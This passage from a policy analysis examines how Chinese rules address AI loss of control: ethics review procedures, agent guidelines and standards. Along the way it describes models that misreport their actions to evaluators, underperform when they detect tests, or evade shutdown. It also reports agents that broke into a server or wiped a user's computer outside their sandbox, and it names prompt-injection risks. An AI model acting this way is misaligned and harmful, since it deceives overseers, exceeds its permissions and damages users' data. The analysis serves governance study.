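But each of these terms has a plain behavioural meaning. In this sense, a model deceives evaluators if it misreports its actions when doing so earns a better score. It underperforms strategically if its results drop whenever the input contains signs of a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not need minds to recognise emissions tests and run cleaner during them. Engineers wrote that behaviour into the cars' software, whereas a model may develop similar behaviour that its developers never intended.

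Hu Naying, who helps run safety governance research at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state institute, takes much the same view in 新华每日电讯's *AI越界警示* (2026) ("A warning from AI overstepping"). Hu writes that recent incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control, still less that it has a consciousness of its own. Hu adds that behaviour resembling deception does not show human-like intent either, but can still cause real harm.

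### What self-awareness would add

Self-awareness could mean at least three things in the 2024 scenario. It could mean that the AI has experiences and knows they are its own. It could mean only that the AI has accurate information about itself, for example that it is a model and someone is testing it. Or it could be shorthand for a wish to keep existing.

Of these, only self-awareness clearly requires a mind, and it contributes least to the danger. An AI that gathers resources, copies itself, seeks power and competes with people for control would be just as alarming without it. An AI that was self-aware but did none of these things would not threaten anyone's control.

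Information about itself, however, can let a model recognise a test. The 2026 edition cites this ability in its box on unexpected behaviour, but does not call it self-awareness. Testers can measure this ability by comparing how a model behaves in obvious tests and in realistic ones.

Even if self-awareness would lead an AI to want to survive and therefore to seek power, as a defender of the 2024 wording might argue, a system does not need to value its own life to avoid shutdown. It only needs a task that it cannot finish while it is off. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses this idea when it looks for "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. It focuses on the level of this ability at which a model could undermine human control if nobody added further safeguards. Google calls the approach exploratory and has not set explicit criteria for acceptable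 risk for it, so the approach needs more work before a regulator could copy it as a threshold.

### Why a goal is enough

The case for regulating without settling the question of minds has five steps:

1. A system that pursues a task chooses actions that help to complete it.
2. Some of those actions may be ones that people have forbidden, including avoiding shutdown.
3. The harm comes from the actions. Deleted files are gone whether or not the system felt anything when it deleted them.
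4. Logs and repeated trials can reveal actions, while no agreed test can reveal experience.
5. A regulator can therefore forbid the actions and check for them without deciding whether the system has a mind.

Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, explained the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face in almost these terms in 央视新闻's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) ("How can countries hold the line together when AI oversteps?"). Zeng said that AI learns to solve problems by immoral means from the internet, which is full of examples of people doing so, and that developers had not trained the agents well enough to reject such means. He said the agents did not intend to hurt anyone but pursued the task in an unacceptable way, which he sees as the real risk of AI.

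*自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* ("As autonomy grows, how can AI agents stay within safe limits?") (李, 2026) reports a similar but smaller accident that Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, described at a computing conference. One of Xu's students told an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. The agent needed neither malice nor awareness to do this, and a rule that confined it to the sandbox by technical means would have helped whether or not it had them.

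A speaker at the same conference proposed four limits that would suit such a rule. An AI may plan but not rewrite its final goal, improve itself but not approve its own upgrades, and use resources and call tools but not give itself more resources or wider permissions. The limits partly overlap with the 2024 scenario, particularly on the gathering of resources, but leave out self-awareness. An auditor could check three of them against records of upgrades, resources and permissions. The limit on goals is harder to check because a model's final goal is not written down anywhere an auditor can read it.

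That difficulty affects the first step of the argument too. A model that breaks rules may be following a stable aim, or it may be repeating habits from its training data, as Zeng's explanation suggests. Better training might remove a habit, but a model with a stable aim may find another way to pursue it when its developers block the first. Regulators would like to know which it is, so they cannot ignore everything that happens inside a model. But knowing how a model selects its actions would still leave open whether it is conscious.

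Ordinary definitions of loss of control don't mention minds either. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), starts from the general meaning of control, keeping something within bounds, because according to the paper, Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control for AI. Loss of control then means that a thing stops working according to set rules or people's wishes, and that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A runaway train would meet both conditions. Apollo Research likewise looked at how aviation, the nuclear industry and cybersecurity define the term before proposing its own scale.

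Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), also borrows from industrial safety. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, compares an AI disaster to a "Chernobyl accident" and recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy. Engineers need all three for a reactor even though it has no aims. The comparison is limited, because a reactor does not look for ways around its safety systems.

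### Could the rules treat it as a product defect?

If loss of control doesn't require a mind, a sceptic may ask why China needs new rules for it. On this view, a model that disables its shutdown script is a faulty product, like a car whose brakes fail, and the company that supplies it should be held responsible.

Much in the texts supports this view. TC260 lists such behaviour as a defect. According to 央广网, Framework 3.0 gives companies the main responsibility in a system that also includes government supervision and industry self-discipline. At the conference that 李 covered, Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, said that agents cannot bear legal responsibility, which must fall on the people, organisations and platforms behind them. Yu wants every agent to have a digital identity so that investigators can trace it to whoever is behind it. Keeping responsibility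 with people also stops a company from blaming its software.

The sceptic is therefore right about who should be held responsible, but the service rules do not cover enough of what can go wrong. They define a fault mainly as bad content in a service for the public. Suppose a laboratory's unreleased agent breaks into another company's server without producing any illegal content. The agent is defective, yet it falls outside the Generative AI Measures. The laboratory might still have to pay damages under general liability law, but only after the harm is done, and compensation would be useless in the gravest case, where people can no longer regain control.

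A defect also needs a standard to measure it against. The filing standard does not specify how reliably a model should stop, whereas inspectors know how quickly a car should. Such a standard could measure whether people can control a model's operation and whether they can interrupt it, two properties TC260 names in the 2026 box. 新华每日电讯 carried a similar proposal from Hu, who wants developers to train models to stay within limits on their actions as well as their output. Hu also wants safeguards that do not depend on the model, since a prompt that forbids going online is no substitute for cutting the connection. These proposals treat AI as a product and still go well beyond the current service rules.

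### Which language makes the danger look remote?

The other objection is that talk of self-aware machines makes loss of control sound like science fiction, so officials postpone dealing with it. The 2024 text fits this objection, since TC260 placed uncontrollable AI "in the future" and listed few measures against it. The 2026 edition treats much of the problem as a present defect for developers to deal with. The change of wording cannot fully explain this shift, because by 2026 there were also new incidents to describe.

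Some critics of takeover stories take the incidents seriously. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) rejects what she calls "cult-like deference toward all-powerful computer systems", yet argues that China and the United States should slow their race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, told the conference that his field never worries about how wicked an agent is. He sees agents as clever but naive, and very easy to mislead. His view is a useful correction for everyday security, but it fits an agent that an attacker has tricked better than one that breaks rules to finish its own task.

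Yang Qingfeng's group at Fudan University argues in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) that the opposite habit, treating AI as a tool, is short-sighted because it hides how advanced AI differs from other tools. The record of the service rules gives them some support, since reviewers who think of a chatbot as a tool for producing text test the text it produces. Describing what a system does avoids both problems, because it gives inspectors something to look for now without assuming that the system will remain a passive tool.

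### If the machine did have a mind

The Fudan group goes further than any of the official texts by describing superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, as a new kind of subject that may have first-person experience and a tendency to preserve itself. The group also cites two Chinese philosophers on the scale of the change. Wang Tian'en thinks that human-like intelligence evolving by itself, or merging with people, would have extraordinary consequences for what exists. Zhao Tingyang writes of "ontological events", which give human life a new starting point. Zhao's revised definition includes any invention that changes the structure of civilisation, so a machine without a mind could qualify.

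Yang and colleagues do not claim that current AI has a mind. In the Chinese edition of their report, they discuss an American man who died by suicide after becoming emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini. They treat the relationship as dangerous even though they call the chatbot an algorithmic system without consciousness or the capacity for responsibility. They also think tool thinking can deal with loss of control during ordinary use, and they object to tool thinking mainly when it is applied to superintelligence.

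A mind would make more difference to the remedy than to the danger. TC260 wants AI to remain under human control at all times, while the Fudan group proposes a contract between people and machines. In the future it imagines, a superintelligence has the same vote on amendments as a person who refuses all AI enhancement. The group argues on practical grounds that without equal votes the contract would be a command, which people could not force a superintelligence to obey. This is hard to reconcile with its promise elsewhere that humans will keep the final decision, and it relies on the superintelligence respecting a vote it could ignore.

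Their design for nearer-term systems is much closer to ordinary safety engineering. A monitor compares the running model's prediction errors with those of a reference model and adds up the differences. If the total passes a limit people have set, the system stops and checks for conflicting rules. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public decides any conflict the system cannot resolve. The monitor would work the same way whether or not the model had a mind.

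## Do the ethics review rules bind developers of highly autonomous systems?

China already requires some AI developers to submit a project to a committee of scientists, ethicists and lawyers before starting work. This duty comes from research ethics, an area the science ministry leads, so it can apply to a laboratory that never offers anything to the public. If the project is a highly autonomous system for a dangerous setting, a panel of outside experts must also approve it. A hospital's automatic triage system would normally go to such a panel, but a general coding agent probably would not, even if it were far more capable.

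### How an ethics review works

The basic rules are in the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (the Ethics Review Measures), which China's Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued in September 2023. They took effect that December. The other issuers include the education and industry ministries and a committee of the Central Military Commission, but not the CAC. According to Han Kun, ethics review in China had previously concentrated on medicine and the life sciences, and earlier documents on the ethics of technology in general contained few workable procedures.

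Article 4 makes universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for reviewing their own projects. An organisation that works on life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically "sensitive" areas, a term the Measures do not define. An organisation without a suitable committee must commission another committee in writing to do the review.

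Review is compulsory for research on people or laboratory animals, and for other work that may raise ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Research that uses personal data also requires review, which could cover many language models because their training data may include personal data.

A committee has at least seven members, including technical experts, specialists in fields such as ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation. At least five must attend a normal meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree. The committee usually has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. For AI projects, it must check that algorithms and models are reliable and controllable, and that the developer has a reasonable emergency plan. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life.

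The committee reviews an approved project again, generally within 12 months, and can suspend or end it. The project leader must also report any change of plan that may have altered the risks.

Article 47 lists the violations, such as forging review documents, starting without approval or going beyond what the committee approved. It sets no fines and leaves punishment to other laws. Organisations investigate most violations themselves. If the organisation or its head is suspected, the case goes to the authority above it or, where there is none, to the provincial science department.

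### What the entry on autonomous systems covers

A list attached to the Measures names seven kinds of research that need a second review by outside experts, called expert re-review. Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin count the list and the re-review among the Measures' main innovations in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (2024) ("Interpreting and implementing the Ethics Review Measures").

The seventh entry covers research and development of "automated decision-making systems with a high degree of autonomy", but only when the systems are for "scenarios involving safety or personal health risks". Every part of this wording is open to interpretation.

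The Measures do not define "a high degree of autonomy". It could mean that nobody approves each decision, that the system works for a long time unaided, or that it chooses its own methods. A thermostat meets the first condition, but hardly anyone would call it highly autonomous. If the approval of each decision is what matters, a developer could avoid the entry by having a person confirm hundreds of decisions a shift. A better test would be whether that person has the time and information to catch a bad decision before it takes effect.

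The Personal Information Protection Law defines "automated decision-making" more narrowly, as the use of software to assess individuals' habits, interests, health, finances or credit and then make a decision. The Measures do not adopt this definition, but a lawyer could borrow it to argue that an agent writing code does not make decisions of this kind.

The settings may be much wider than the English suggests. The Chinese text has the word *deng* (等, "and the like") after the two risks, and it uses *anquan*, which covers security as well as safety. The industry ministry reproduces this wording in its 2026 explanation of the AI rules, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* ("Strengthening AI ethics governance"). Hospitals, roads and chemical plants clearly qualify. A company's computer network might too, since an agent working there could cause a security breach.

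The word for development, *yanfa* (研发), covers research as well as product development, so the duty begins long before launch. But the entry applies to systems *for* certain settings (*mianxiang*, 面向, literally "facing"), and a general-purpose model is not for any one setting. The entry on public opinion, next to it on the list, covers "algorithmic models, applications, and systems", while the entry on autonomy covers only systems. The drafters may not have weighed each word that carefully, but a developer trying to keep a general-purpose model out of re-review would have the better textual argument.

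### Expert re-review, step by step

1. The organisation's own committee decides whether the project is on the list.
2. If it is, the committee carries out its normal review. Only a project that passes goes further.
3. The organisation applies to the provincial authority or the ministry responsible for its industry, and attaches the committee's opinion.
4. That authority forms a panel of at least five experts, including technical peers and specialists in fields such as ethics and law. Members of the first committee cannot sit on it.
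5. The panel considers whether the committee's opinion follows the rules and assesses the risks reasonably. Two-thirds of all the panel's experts must agree on approval or refusal.
6. The authority generally replies within 30 days of receiving the application, and the committee makes its final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion.
7. The organisation registers an approved project on a national platform within 30 days. The committee then checks the project at least every six months, and a major change in risk requires another re-review.

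The weak point is the first step, deciding whether a project is on the list. If a developer's own committee decides that it is not, no outside expert will see the project unless somebody complains or an official asks.

The panel also examines the committee's opinion and the supporting papers, and it can ask the researchers to explain their work, but the procedure does not require it to test the system. The panel may learn from these steps that a developer has no plan for stopping a system, but not that the stop command fails. In judging the first opinion, the panel must also take account of the needs of technological development and conditions in China, which an expert who favours approval can cite.

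### The exemption and the entry on public opinion

Article 34 exempts a listed activity from expert re-review if it is already subject to state approval or similar regulation, and that regulation includes compliance with ethical requirements. This avoids two official checks on the same question. The developer's own committee must still conduct the first review.

For AI, the exemption matters most together with the list's sixth entry, which covers models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social awareness. This entry is similar to the CAC's test for which services must file, but it applies from the research stage. It is not limited to dangerous settings. A large language model intended for a public chatbot would almost certainly fall under it.

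The developer of a general-purpose model may have to seek outside expert review because the model could sway public opinion, even though the entry on autonomy does not clearly cover it. The experts would still see the committee's full opinion, including any conclusions about controllability. But if the chatbot has to be filed with the CAC, the developer can argue that the exemption applies. The algorithm provisions support this argument because they already require providers to have their own ethics review system.

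The AI-specific measures of 2026 support it too. Under Article 26, a system can skip expert re-review if it has been registered or filed under the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, provided those procedures cover ethics. The industry ministry says this reduces the burden on companies. But the filing tests assess a chatbot's answers, so a filing could replace a review that at least covers control with one that does not. A system that stays in-house has no filing, so it gets no exemption on this ground.

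### A triage system and a coding agent

Suppose a city hospital and a software company are developing a system for the emergency department. It reads patients' symptoms and test results, ranks the patients by urgency and sends each one to a doctor or the waiting room. Nurses do not approve each decision. The project meets every condition in the entry on autonomy.

Seven of the nine members of the hospital's ethics committee attend the meeting, and five must vote for the project. The hospital then applies to the province, which forms a panel of five, four of whom must agree. If the panel thinks the committee underestimated what would happen when the software ranks a stroke patient too low, the panel can refuse, and the committee must base its decision on that refusal.

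The developers could change the result by having a nurse make every decision, with the software only giving advice. The system would then probably not be highly autonomous, though the first committee would still have to review it because it uses patients' data. If the system needed a licence as a medical device and the licensing authority checked its ethics, the hospital could skip the panel under Article 34.

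Suppose a company in Shenzhen is building a coding agent for its own programmers. The agent writes and runs programs, installs software and works overnight without supervision. It is more autonomous than the triage system by any ordinary measure, but the company's committee can reasonably decide that it is not on the list.

| Part of the entry | Triage system | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
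| Highly autonomous | Yes, if no nurse approves each decision | Yes |
| Automated decision-making | Yes | Arguable |
| Setting with safety or health risks | Yes, an emergency department | Only if "safety" includes network security |
| Development for that setting | Yes | Probably not, since it is for programming in general |
| Expert re-review | Required, unless another approval covers ethics | Probably not required |

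If the company adapts the agent to run a chemical plant, the new project is on the list. If a hospital buys the agent and builds it into a system that adjusts patients' medicines, the hospital's project is on the list, but the company's original work still is not. The hospital is then responsible for the review, and it knows its patients well but may know very little about how the agent behaves when somebody tries to stop it.

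The coding agent may still need an ordinary review if the company accepts that the agent could pose a risk to public order or one of the other interests in Article 2. The review committee would then have to consider controllability, but the company appoints that committee, and only its members would vote on the agent.

### What the AI measures of 2026 add

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft AI-specific rules, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), in August 2025. Ten bodies issued the final version on 20 March 2026, and it took effect the same day. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) shows that the CAC was one of them this time. The new measures supplement the 2023 ones, which still apply where the new measures have no rule.

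Their most useful addition is a fuller description of control. The 2023 text only required algorithms and models to be controllable. Article 15 of the 2026 text, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), tells reviewers to consider three points under the heading of controllability and trustworthiness:

- whether the system is robust enough for open environments, extreme situations and interference;
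- whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation;
- whether the developer has plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies.

The point about users' ability to intervene clearly concerns control rather than content, and a reviewer can raise it before a developer builds the system. But the measures set no pass mark and require no test. They also do not mention systems that hide their abilities or work around an instruction to stop, although a reviewer could ask about this when judging whether users can intervene.

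The final text differs from the draft in several ways that matter for control:

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must form a committee | Organisations with the necessary conditions | Organisations doing AI research and development, in line with Article 4 of the 2023 Measures |
| Risks the developer must assess | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from the expected applications |
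| Emergencies | Developer can take timely remedial measures | Developer has drawn up monitoring and emergency plans |
| Outside service centres | Can carry out reviews and re-reviews | The same, but not both for one project |
| Laws named for penalties | Law on Progress of Science and Technology | Also the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |
| List for expert re-review | Three AI entries | The same three |

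The change makes the risk assessment less useful for general-purpose agents, which may well cause harm outside the uses their developers expected. The draft would have required developers to consider at least misuse. The final text adds monitoring and early warning, which could catch some of these problems later.

The final version probably does not require every university, institute and company that develops AI to set up a committee, although Geopolitechs reads it that way. Article 9 refers back to the 2023 Measures, which require a committee only for research in sensitive areas, and Article 12 provides for organisations that have no committee. Geopolitechs also reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but none of the 37 articles in its translation contains this requirement.

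The industry ministry took the three AI-related entries from the 2023 list almost unchanged and left out the four on genetics, embryos and brain implants. The third AI entry concerns systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health. In 2023 the drafters could hardly have had today's agents in mind, but agents were well known by March 2026, and the drafters still limited the entry on autonomy to certain settings.

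Service centres are for organisations that cannot run a competent committee of their own. aisafetychina reported that the state institute CAICT was considering setting one up, and that CAICT and a state standards institute planned standards on risk assessment and on the skills reviewers need. A centre would probably have more AI expertise than a small company's committee. It would also be less dependent on the developer, although the developer would still be its client.

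### Measures in name, guidance in rank

Both texts are normative documents rather than departmental rules, even though they are called "measures", because the ministries issued them by notice and not by signed order. The science ministry's website lists the 2023 text among normative documents. According to the 2023 notice, the Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body, had agreed to that text. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the AI text a "trial guideline".

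Documents of this rank cannot create penalties, so both texts refer to other laws for punishment. The most relevant is the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, which since its 2021 amendment has required research institutes, universities and companies to review the ethics of their work. For research that violates ethics, it allows officials to order corrections, recover public money and confiscate illegal gains. In serious cases, they can bar offenders from publicly funded research for a time.

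The duty to hold a review is therefore binding because a statute requires it, but the details of the list and the criteria are only guidance. A state university or a central state-owned company answers to the ministries that issued the notices and will normally treat them as orders. A private AI company that funds its own research has less reason to follow them, because losing public money is little threat to it.

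Provinces can go further than the national text. The Chongqing science bureau's *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* ("Operating guidelines for ethics review", 2024) extends review to activities involving the management, development, supply and use of AI. This would make it easier to bring the coding agent under review, but the guidelines are also a normative document.

### Is this China's nearest binding rule on autonomy?

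There is a fairly strong case that the ethics review rules bind developers of highly autonomous systems. The duty applies to named kinds of organisation and begins before development. It covers in-house systems, which the filing rules do not, and a committee can stop a project already under way. The Framework is not binding. The planned mandatory standard on agents could become stricter than the ethics rules, but it is unfinished and will not cover in-house systems.

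The ethics review rules bind developers only to a procedure. A laboratory must have its committee consider whether people can control the system, but it complies even if the committee accepts a poor answer.

A developer that appoints and pays for its own review committee has an obvious conflict of interest. The Measures require outside members, independence and rules on conflicts of interest, and self-review has a practical advantage, since a company's own engineers understand an unreleased system better than officials do. But even a committee acting in good faith may lack the competence to review a system. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, told Zhang Fan (张帆, 2026), in *AI与伦理* ("AI and ethics"), that the ability of review committees varies widely between institutions. Liu wants committees to include specialists in the technology under review, or at least to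 hire independent advisers. Ethics review is far more established in medicine than in AI, so AI committees are unlikely to be better.

The vague terms further weaken self-review, because a committee that wants to avoid expert re-review can choose the narrow reading of "highly autonomous" or of "safety". At the founding of a national society for the ethics of technology in November 2026, the scholar Jiang Xiaojuan said that the field's principles were hard to apply because it lacked concrete measures. Liu Yin (刘垠, 2026), in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* ("Pooling disciplines to serve ethics governance"), reports that Jiang also thought technology was changing faster than the rules. Vague wording does let a careful committee include a new kind of agent without waiting for a new list, but careful committees need the rule least.

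The most serious objection is that no public report names an AI developer that officials have punished, or a highly autonomous system that an expert panel has refused, under either set of measures. Such decisions may have gone unreported, because the rules require organisations to register listed projects but do not require anyone to publish the decisions. A refusal by a company's own committee would normally stay inside the company. Even so, a company deciding whether to carry out a review has no public example of what happens to companies that skip it.

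The industry ministry's plans suggest that expert re-review of AI was still rare in 2026. In May the ministry announced a pilot, to run from 1 June to 30 November, in provinces with national AI pilot zones. Each province was to nominate one or two cities. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) reports that provincial authorities were to set up procedures for high-risk projects and hold at least three expert reviews. A ministry with a steady flow of cases would probably not need to set so low a target. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026) reports that in August a vice minister, Xin Guobin, said several cities were being organised to carry out reviews, but it does not give the number completed.

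The ministry also had other risks in mind when it set up the pilot. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the growing problems that prompted it. Officials had heard of loss-of-control risk, since a research institute linked to the ministry had listed it among five ethical risks of AI in *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* ("Research on AI ethics risks and governance") in April 2025. Reviewers trained mainly on discrimination cases may still ask whether users can intervene in a system, but they will have little practice in judging the answer.

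The pilot could lead to a clearer rule, because the ministry wants its expert reviews to inform changes to the list. The industry and science ministries, working with other departments, can revise the list without a new law. They could add general-purpose agents above a certain level of ability, regardless of where they are used. The Shenzhen company would then have to submit its coding agent to outside experts for review, unless a filing exempted it.

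## What do the 2026 documents on AI agents require, and of whom?

The most important document on AI agents that Chinese authorities issued in 2026, a joint policy paper from May, tells ministries what to work on and encourages companies to help. None of the main documents issued that year gives developers an enforceable duty to keep an agent under control. A mandatory standard could create such a duty, but its drafters have until about the end of 2027 to finish it.

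### When a mistake becomes an action

A chatbot does harm mainly through the text people read, so a regulator can tell the provider to filter that text. But an agent asked to free up space on a laptop could delete the owner's family photographs before anyone reads anything. A content filter would let the delete command through because it contains no banned words.

TC260 says in Framework 3.0 that agents now have permission to use networks, run programs and handle files, and that faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations if the limits on the model, the sandbox and the live monitoring are too weak. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) points out that decisions that once looked like ordinary product design, such as whether an agent may make payments, email customers or approve loans, may increasingly become regulatory questions.

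Officials first had to deal with these risks on a large scale because of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Chinese users nicknamed "Lobster". According to a guide by the industry alliance AIIA (2026), OpenClaw connects a language model to the user's computer and can run system commands, open files and operate the browser. Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) reported that several local governments offered financial incentives for projects such as OpenClaw. The major Chinese cloud platforms let customers install it with one click.

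On 10 March 2026 CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre, issued an alert about OpenClaw's "extremely fragile" default security settings, according to Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*. The alert covered four dangers:

- prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page;
- malicious plug-ins, which can steal keys or install backdoors;
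- known software flaws that attackers could exploit;
- "misoperation", in which the agent misunderstands its user and deletes emails or important production data.

Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026) describes misoperation, the only one of the four risks that requires no attacker. The other three are familiar security problems, made worse by how much of the computer the agent can operate. Liao and Chen's *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (2026) explains that once attackers get in, they can easily take over the whole system.

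Other agencies soon followed. On 11 March the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises. They included the principle of least privilege, meaning that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Two days later a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many installations were directly exposed to the internet. According to China Daily's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, later guidelines advised people to run OpenClaw on a separate device or in an isolated environment, never with administrator rights, and asked cloud companies to carry out security assessments.

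This advice was for the people who run the agent and the companies that host it. Addressing them was practical because anyone can download OpenClaw and run it at home, while the CAC's filing system depends on a provider that offers a service to the public. But this approach left users responsible for limiting a program that many of them barely understood.

### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

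On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the industry ministry issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* (智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见). The agencies "printed and distributed" (印发) the Opinions instead of promulgating them by signed order, so the Opinions are a normative document.

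They are also largely a plan for promoting agents. Of the 38 numbered points, 19 describe uses for agents, from managing power grids to organising evidence for courts, and ten deal with security and governance. In the CAC's published answers to journalists, an official called the document a concrete measure for carrying out the State Council's "AI+" plan, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027.

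These are the points that bear most closely on control, based on the full translation by Geopolitechs:

| Point | What it calls for | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tools to detect, intervene in, block and recover from non-compliant behaviour | Not specified |
| 6 | Users keep the final decision, and agents stay within what users have authorised | Not specified |
| 7 | Built-in rules and guardrails, and traceable records in key settings | Not specified |
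| 8 | Protection against "loss of operational control", and research into testing | Not specified |
| 11 | Filing, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors | The CAC and sector regulators |
| 14 | Voluntary credit ratings that penalise, among other things, hiding defects | Industry bodies |

Point 8 lists data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering, system vulnerabilities and loss of operational control, but does not define the last term. Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a bilingual text of the CAC's answers, contains the similar phrase "behavioral loss-of-control" (行为失控), alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. The CAC official attributed all three to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. The industry pact of November 2026 lists the same three risks. In both texts, the phrase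 most naturally means that an agent misbehaves.

Point 6 describes control most clearly. It divides decisions into those that only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. An email assistant, for example, might sort messages by itself, ask before deleting any, and let the user decide whether to accept a job offer. Users would also have the right to know what the agent decides for itself, and the final say over it. But the Opinions do not specify which decisions belong in which group. They also do not specify whether the user must be able to stop an action before it takes effect, so the final say might come too late to prevent an unwanted payment.

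### Duties or directions?

Press accounts differ on how binding the Opinions are. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) and the law firm DLA Piper call them guidelines. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) uses both "guidelines" and "rules". City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that the document "mandates" human oversight and "strictly bans" addictive algorithms. The Straits Times treats point 2, on detecting and blocking, as a requirement for developers.

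The text does not support the stronger readings. The sentence about detecting and blocking appears in a part on strengthening the industry's technical foundations. In the Chinese text published by the newsletter Sinocism, it calls for the development of tools such as anomaly detection, to improve the ability to deal with agents' "non-compliant" behaviour (非合规行为). It mentions no developer, deadline or required level of performance. Chinese policy papers often omit the subject of a sentence, so the lack of a named developer proves little by itself. But the same point also calls for research on agent frameworks and better development tools, which is a programme for the whole industry that no single company could breach.

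"Non-compliant" is also broader than it may seem. Under point 5, agents should follow the law and mainstream social values, so tools for blocking non-compliant behaviour could equally stop an agent from posting banned content. The supposed ban on addictive algorithms comes from point 5 too, which calls for faster research into policies, regulations and ethical norms and for guarding against addiction among children and older people.

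The CAC added to the confusion in its published answers about the Opinions. Asked about their "specific requirements", the official replied that safety, reliability and trustworthiness were baseline requirements. But the rest of the reply was about principles, technical measures and industry self-regulation, and the official did not mention punishment.

The Opinions therefore give directions to officials and industry but set no penalties. Their final part only directs the three agencies to coordinate, refine supporting policies and monitor progress. The credit ratings in point 14 come closest to a sanction, but companies join the scheme voluntarily and any disciplinary action must have a legal basis.

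Point 11 is the most likely to lead to real duties. It tells regulators to decide where agents may operate in sensitive sectors and to apply filing, testing and recalls there "in accordance with laws" and standards. For lower-risk uses, such as office work and entertainment, it relies on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and self-discipline. Geopolitechs expects agents for medical diagnosis, financial risk control or government approvals to face much stricter conditions than general office agents. Like the ethics review list, this grading depends on where an agent is used, so a very capable coding agent could again end up in the lighter group.

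### TC260's report and its proposed standards

Standards could turn some of these directions into requirements. In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on the safety of autonomous agents, which aisafetychina summarised. TC260 organised the risks by four agent capabilities: perceiving surroundings, planning, remembering and acting. It identified 11 threats across them and suggested countermeasures for each threat.

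Most of the report deals with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But its countermeasures also include "behavioral scope and autonomy constraints", which limit what an agent may do without asking, and "system intervention mechanisms", which let someone interrupt it. aisafetychina sees these two measures as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

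The report binds nobody. In the foreword to a similar report on industrial robots, TC260's secretariat describes its research reports as technical reference and support for decisions about standards. The agent report probably has the same role. TC260 proposed eight standards in it and gave six of them priority for the next one to two years, so those six would be due between spring 2027 and spring 2028. The proposals include these five:

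| Proposed standard | Progress after the proposal |
|---|---|
| Basic security framework for agents | First on the priority list, and the likeliest to appear soon |
| Security testing and evaluation | The Opinions call for research into testing methods |
| Secure connections between agents | TC260 has consulted on a guide to a related subject, agent interaction |
| Security of several agents working together | The Opinions call for basic research on cooperation between agents |
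| Security classification of agent applications | The Opinions call for grading by setting and impact |

The steps in the second column are related work, not drafts of the standards. Testing matters most for control because the filing standard includes no test of whether a model stops on command.

### Guides now, a mandatory standard later

TC260 has moved faster with practice guides, which have no legal force. On 1 July 2026 it released one to help individuals and organisations assess, deploy, operate and retire agents securely, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. Retirement is easy to overlook, but an agent nobody uses any more may still have its passwords and permissions.

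On 29 July TC260 published two more drafts, on AI browsers and on interactions between agents, and took comments until 12 August. The drafts are for providers of browsers, agents and tools (USITO, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026) lists processing the responses as the next stage for the interaction guide.

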